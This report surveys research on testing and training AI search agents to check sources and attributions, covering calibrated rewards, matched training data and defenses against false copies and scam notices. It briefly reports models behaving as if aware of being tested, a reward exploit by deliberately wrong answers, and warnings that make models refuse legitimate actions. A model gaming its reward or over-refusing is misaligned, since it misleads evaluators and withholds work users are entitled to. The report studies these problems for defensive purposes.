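GPT-5.5 also rated 60 websites from its own knowledge and got 55.7% right, compared with about a third expected from guessing among the three equally common ratings. The researchers' own system, which never saw a site's name and judged its articles for accuracy, bias, propaganda and misleading titles, got 92% right. Access to the articles doesn't fully explain the difference. On the full set of 300 sites, GPT-5.5 got 58.9% right even with up to five articles from each, compared with 88.4% for the system. The system could also look up evidence on Google and had learned from the ratings of other sites.

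The system could also make mistakes when it had too few articles from a site. It rated Fox News highly credible based on one neutral article, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates the outlet's credibility low. In the main experiment, it made no mistakes on sites with at least eight articles.

When a site has no known reputation, a model should be less certain about the site, not more certain that it is bad. Researchers can test this by asking the model to rate good and bad sites that are equally unfamiliar.

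### Memory, changing pages and models that notice a test

A model may do well on a test because the answers were in its training data. Many fact-checkers have written about the invented Bezos quotation, so a recent model could reject it without searching. The tester can ask every question once with search turned off and set aside the items the model gets right. Some of those answers will be right by chance, so asking each question a few times is safer.

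New statements and obscure subjects also help keep a model from relying on memory. Sakib and colleagues chose little-known Wikipedia articles for this reason, and they made 63% of the fictional editors' accounts at least two years old so that agents couldn't rely on account age. Invented experts also avoid the problem of memory, but a model may notice that it has never heard of them and reject whatever they say. A test that uses invented experts should give them genuine statements as often as fake ones.

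Live pages can change during a test. ThePrint removed the Bezos quotation from its article, so an agent that ran in June and one that ran in October would have seen different evidence. A frozen copy of the pages gives every model the same task. It should include the archived versions, profiles and university pages that a careful agent would open, since an agent can't get credit for checking a page that the copy leaves out. A smaller test on the live web can then show whether the results hold there.

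Models may also notice that they are being tested. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when Gemini 3 Pro was asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI, the summary of its reasoning referred to the text as "a purely fictional scenario". A model that thinks test pages are fictional might accept anything on them, or check them much more carefully than it would for a real user.

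Testers can make the test less obvious by putting the attributions into ordinary tasks, such as summarizing a debate, and using realistic dates and page addresses. An even split of genuine and fake attributions is efficient for estimating d′, but a model that detects so many fakes may become more suspicious than usual. A second run with about 5% fakes would show whether c changes. That run would need many more items, because 400 would include only 20 fakes.

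## Training models to check sources without distrusting everything

A developer might train a model on many genuine and fake attributions, hoping it gets better at telling them apart (a higher d′) without becoming more suspicious in general. What the model learns depends on which examples the developer collects.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 attributions. The 500 fakes all come from social media, because fact-checkers often write about viral posts, and the 500 genuine ones come from newspapers and university websites. A model that rejects everything on social media and accepts everything else gets all 1,000 right without checking anything, so training wouldn't teach it to check. On the real web, it would reject Terence Tao's posts and accept the Bezos quotation in ThePrint. Relying on a feature that happens to predict the answer in the training data is called shortcut learning.

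The model can also learn to use fame and plausibility as shortcuts. If most invented quotations name celebrities, it may learn to doubt celebrities. If most are outrageous, it may reject genuine remarks that sound outrageous.

### Matched examples

To remove these shortcuts, the developer can pair each genuine attribution with a fake one that appears on the same platform, names an equally famous person and makes an equally plausible claim. The model then can't use those features to tell the two apart. The four versions of Ines Lindqvist's warning from the test above would also work for training, as long as the developer tests the model on different experts.

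Balancing each feature separately isn't enough, as this invented training set shows:

| | Social media | News sites |
|---|---|---|
| Famous experts | 100 fake | 100 genuine |
| Obscure experts | 100 genuine | 100 fake |

Even if half of the social media examples and half of the examples with famous experts are fake, a model can still get every answer right without checking sources by using the two features together. To prevent this, the developer needs equal numbers of genuine and fake examples for every combination of features. Adding plausibility as a third feature makes eight combinations.

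The wording of a claim can also reveal whether it is true. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) wrote true and false claims that were identical except for the answer, but a simple classifier that looked only at which words appeared still distinguished them slightly better than chance, scoring 0.60 to 0.68 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *DeepStress* (2026), a test for search agents, varies a document's apparent trustworthiness and its accuracy separately, so a respectable-looking page can be wrong. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends varying a source's date and provenance while keeping the possible answers the same, and reporting how often a model switches answers when it shouldn't.

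Half of the matched examples are fake, so a model trained on them may learn to expect that half of all attributions are fake. If 95% of attributions are genuine where the model will work, a model that has found no evidence either way should put the chance that an attribution is genuine at 95%, not 50%. To avoid this error, developers could vary the share of fakes during training and tell the model the share each time.

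### A reward for honest probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the reward only penalizes accepting fakes, the best strategy is to reject everything.

A better reward subtracts the same squared error that a tester can use, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the model's probability that an attribution is genuine and *y* is 1 if it is genuine and 0 if it is not. It also subtracts a small penalty for each check. The following figures are invented for illustration and assume that 70% of attributions are genuine and that the penalty is 0.02 per check.

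| Strategy | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | 0.70 |
| Always answer 1 | 0.30 |
| Always answer 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Check, then answer 0.95 or 0.05 as the evidence warrants | about 0.05, or 0.07 with the cost |

Distrusting every attribution works worst, and checking attributions works best as long as the model's answers are calibrated, meaning that 95% of the attributions it gives a 0.95 probability of being genuine are genuine.

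To see why honesty pays, suppose the evidence supports a probability of *q*. The average loss from answering *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term on the right is zero only when the model answers *q*. The second doesn't depend on the answer, so the model can reduce it only by finding better evidence.

The model should stop checking when another check would reduce its expected squared error by less than the penalty for that check. A second check that moved its confidence from 95% to 98%, or from 5% to 2%, would reduce the expected error by about 0.028, slightly more than the penalty. A third that reached 99% or 1% would reduce it by only about 0.010, so the model should skip it. If the model is already 99% sure, it should skip even the first check. If a mistake would do serious harm, the developer can multiply the squared error for that task so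 that more checking is worthwhile.

More checks can also make a model too suspicious. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) found that models with stronger reasoning tended to label more information as fake. The researchers attribute this to the models running many checks and treating a single failure as proof. If five independent checks each wrongly flagged 5% of genuine attributions, such a model would reject about 23% of them.

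In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a similar reward on ordinary questions. The model gave an answer and its confidence, and scored one point for a correct answer or zero for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions, many with some or all of the relevant paragraphs removed. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 compared with 0.46, so the model was still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar material.

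A model that chooses its own answer may be able to exploit this kind of reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows when this strategy increases the reward. If the squared error counts double, an honest attempt with a 25% chance of success earns −0.125 on average, while a deliberate mistake earns about zero. The incentive disappears if the squared error counts no more than the point for a correct answer. An agent judging a particular post can't use this strategy because it doesn't choose who wrote the post, but an agent that chooses which quotations to report might stick to quotations that are easy to judge.

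### Two training methods from 2024

In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained three small models to use reliability labels. They collected about 15,000 examples in which each document was labeled high, medium or low, and had GPT-3.5 write explanations that used the labels to reach the known answer. They then trained the models on these explanations.

In one test, the models answered news questions from a mixture of real articles and fakes written by AI, all with reliability labels. Every fake article had a low label, and every real news article came from a source labeled reliable. When 75% of the articles were fake, the trained version of Mistral-7B got 61.3% of the answers right, compared with 31.5% for the original model with the same labels. The test therefore shows that a model can learn to follow accurate labels, which is useful if somebody has already judged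 the sources, but a browsing agent usually has to judge them itself.

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to judge when to change their minds. Two small models debated trivia questions, and a program scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or led to. The researchers then trained models to prefer the better of two replies, using similar numbers of cases where the model should resist and where it should give in. For comparison, they trained other models only to resist.

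| Llama 3.1 70B | Adopted misinformation | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Trained only to resist | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Trained to do both | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The model trained only to resist had become almost impossible to correct, while the balanced training improved all three results.

This training probably wouldn't teach a model to check sources, though. The researchers found that they could predict about 96% of one trained model's decisions from how likely it considered each answer. Judging answers this way works for trivia, where the model may recognize the right answer, but it wouldn't help with a remark that an expert made yesterday.

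### Reinforcement learning for search agents

Developers commonly reward search agents for matching a known answer, though *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) also lists rewards for evidence quality and efficient searching. *SOAR* (2026) points out that a reward for the answer alone can't distinguish an agent that used evidence from one that relied on memory. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a reward that gives agents extra points when they answer correctly and another model finds that they meet a list of requirements for cited evidence.

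Neither change necessarily stops an agent from citing copies as separate sources. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had passed an automatic correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the supporting pages did not have independent origins.

Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to grade answers from 1 to 7 by whether the cited sources were independent and whether the answer handled conflicts between them properly. The training data came from 4,607 searches that the researchers altered to cover rare problems. They matched inserted documents to the surrounding ones and put them in random positions so that the grader couldn't simply recognize them. Training raised the share of grades the model got exactly right from 38.3% to 83.9%.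 In a separate comparison, graders trained on balanced, constructed examples were 12.6 to 20.2 percentage points more accurate than graders trained on the same number of naturally occurring ones.

The researchers then used the grader as the only reward for a second model. A different AI judge gave that model's answers an average score of 2.83 before training and 4.19 afterwards. The search results were fixed, so the model learned to use its evidence better but not to look for more. The grading scale would also need to change for attributions, because an answer with only one independent source can't score above 3, even though a recording of Lindqvist's talk is enough to show what she said.

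Yang and colleagues trained the search itself. Their agents answered questions from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and each question had one original passage that stated the answer. The researchers made five kinds of change to the collection:

- adding copies of the original passage
- adding copies of a false claim
- adding copies of the true claim
- rewriting the original to give a different answer
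- deleting the original, in which case the agent should decline to answer

Training had two stages. A larger model first produced example searches using hints about which articles led to the original. The researchers then removed the hints and trained the smaller model on the successful searches.

They then used reinforcement learning. The agent earned 1 point for a correct answer if it had found the original and 0.25 if it hadn't. It earned nothing for declining an answerable question and lost 0.1 points for a wrong answer. It also received a bonus for reaching the original or the articles that led to it.

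The penalty λ determines how sure the agent should be before it answers. Once it has found the original, it should answer if its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is only about 9% when λ is 0.1. A developer who wants an agent to name an expert only when it is at least 80% sure would need a λ of 4.

The main results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Training | Correct answers overturned by eight false copies | Found the original despite eight false copies | Declined when the original was missing |
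|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 58.8% | 7.1% | 49.2% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 67.7% | 15.9% | 1.4% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 37.6% |

Training with the ordinary reward made the model more easily misled by copies and almost stopped it from declining to answer. The EchoSpec training more than halved the effect of the copies, and both stages contributed. But with eight false copies, the trained model answered only 16.7% of the questions correctly. It also declined 27.8% of the time when the original was available, so it was still poor at recognizing when evidence was missing.

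Yang and colleagues also found that the copies worked mainly by getting models to stop searching early. Models that retrieved the original resisted eight copies about as well as one. This suggests training agents to keep looking for the original, since repeated warnings about copies may not help an agent that never reaches it.

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to refuse to act on 249 false notices and to act on 249 matched genuine ones. After training, the models took fewer harmful actions in response to real scams and false claims when they rated credibility first. The protection was weaker without that step, and the effect on legitimate tasks varied between the models. Schuster and colleagues used training to reduce models' preference for repeated tables by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of their preferences between types of source.

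No published experiment appears to train a model to decide whether a named person made a statement. Researchers could adapt EchoSpec by using an expert's own account as the original and adding clones and mirrors of it, but nobody knows whether its gains would carry over to this task.

### Warning prompts, site ratings and checking models

Training is expensive, and developers can't retrain a model they only rent. Cheaper measures leave the model as it is.

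| Measure | Benefit | Effect on genuine sources or tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about false notices, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Harmful actions fell from 29% to 7% | Legitimate actions fell from 89% to 48% |
| Cautious prompt, Qwen2.5-7B | None: eight copies overturned 61.0% of correct answers, up from 58.8% | Precision on ordinary questions rose from 41.1% to 42.0% |
| Site ratings in a fact-checking system | 12.3% better score for the whole system | Not measured separately |
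| Written criticism of the source, 19 models | Acceptance of misleading documents fell from 88.6% to 15.0% | Not tested |
| Filter that removes clusters of similar passages, Qwen2.5-7B | Answers overturned fell from 58.8% to 22.8% | Precision on ordinary questions fell from 41.1% to 40.3% |
| Debate between models, Qwen2.5-7B | Answers overturned fell from 58.8% to 48.4% | Declined to answer 76% of questions with no false copies present |

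The first row comes from Kanaan and colleagues, who tested five models on 196 false notices and matched genuine ones. The notices asked for things like payments or passwords. The warning stopped Gemini from taking many harmful actions, but also nearly half of the legitimate ones. Gemini's d′, calculated from its actions, fell from about 1.8 to 1.4, which could be due to chance. The warning therefore seems to have made Gemini more reluctant to act without making it more selective. It had a negligible effect on Qwen3-14B. The models' credibility ratings became more accurate, but models often acted on notices they had rated untrustworthy.

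Asking for a credibility rating before the task reduced harmful actions by 15 points on average. Like SearchGEO's cautionary instructions, this takes very little effort.

Site ratings are more specific than a general warning. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (Trinh, Nguyen and Hy, 2025) describes a system that uses Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings to exclude sites with mixed or low accuracy, strong political bias or satire. If a site has no rating, the system gives higher scores to addresses ending in .edu, .gov or .org, among other criteria. The system showed a 12.3% improvement in a test on 300 claims, but that figure also reflects better searching and splitting claims into parts.

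A site rating can help an agent avoid a satire website, but it can't distinguish between accounts on the same platform, and Instagram hosts both real experts and @bpd.news. Address endings are also a poor guide, since anyone can register a .org address, and an independent researcher's blog may have neither a rating nor a favored ending.

A separate checking model can assess the particular page instead. *ReliableRAG* (2026) describes one that scores each document's credibility from 0 to 10. To estimate the best possible performance, the researchers gave every Wikipedia document a 10 and every false one a 1. These scores are reasonable for estimating an upper limit, but a checker trained on them could learn to recognize Wikipedia instead of judging credibility.

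Schlichtkrull's experiment shows how much influence a checker could have. A note criticizing the source reduced acceptance of his misleading documents to 15.0% on average, while a sentence refuting the content reduced it only to 39.0%. Every note was justified, but a checker that wrongly criticized a genuine expert might be just as persuasive. Developers therefore need to measure how often a checker wrongly rejects sources before an agent relies on it.

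The last two rows are from Yang and colleagues, who compared their training with existing defenses. The filter worked better than EchoSpec against eight copies but worse against three, where 41.7% of correct answers were still overturned, compared with 23.9% for EchoSpec. The filter may need many similar passages to recognize a group. Using it with the trained model reduced the rate to 12.8% for eight copies, so a developer who can run both should combine them.

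### What happens when people learn to spot falsehoods

Researchers have been trying to teach people the same skill for longer, and they have met the same problem. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) reports that short tips for spotting false news lowered belief in both false and mainstream headlines, but more so for the false ones. The gap between the two grew by 26.5% in a US sample and by 17.5% in a highly educated Indian one. The improvement was still measurable weeks later in the US but not in India.

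*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false information but also made true information seem less credible. This doesn't by itself mean people became worse at telling the two apart.

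Inoculation games, in which players learn manipulation techniques by using them, are disputed more directly. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, reanalyzed five earlier studies of the games Go Viral! and Bad News. When the true and fake items were comparable, players called more of both false after the games but were no better at telling true news from fake.

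Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) replied with *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions*, which reports better results when players also practice judging items and learn whether they were right. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) then combined 33 inoculation experiments, with about 37,000 participants in total, and found that inoculation improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. Sander van der Linden, who helped create Bad News, is an author of both replies, but the larger analysis is good evidence that inoculation can work. The feedback result is also encouraging for model training, where every example can come with the right answer.

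Lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page to look up its publisher in other sources, is closer to what a browsing agent needs. *Lateral reading on the open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022) compared 271 high school students who had six 50-minute lessons with 228 who had their usual classes. Those who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources. The researchers matched the groups instead of assigning students at random, so other differences between the classes may have contributed.

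*Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments with 5,387 people. A pop-up recommending lateral reading improved accuracy when participants didn't know the source. Paying people for correct judgments improved accuracy overall, and the two together worked better than either alone. An agent's reward could work like the payment, by encouraging it to use a technique it has already learned.

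*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) found that people who searched for information about false articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality results. Agents that find only copies of a false claim face much the same problem.

The effect sizes from these studies probably don't carry over to models. People may forget a lesson or not bother to use it, while an agent can run the same check on every page and practice on thousands of examples. But a student who hears that a social media post is fake already knows that many other posts are real. A model trained on badly chosen examples may have little to stop it from concluding that all posts are fake.
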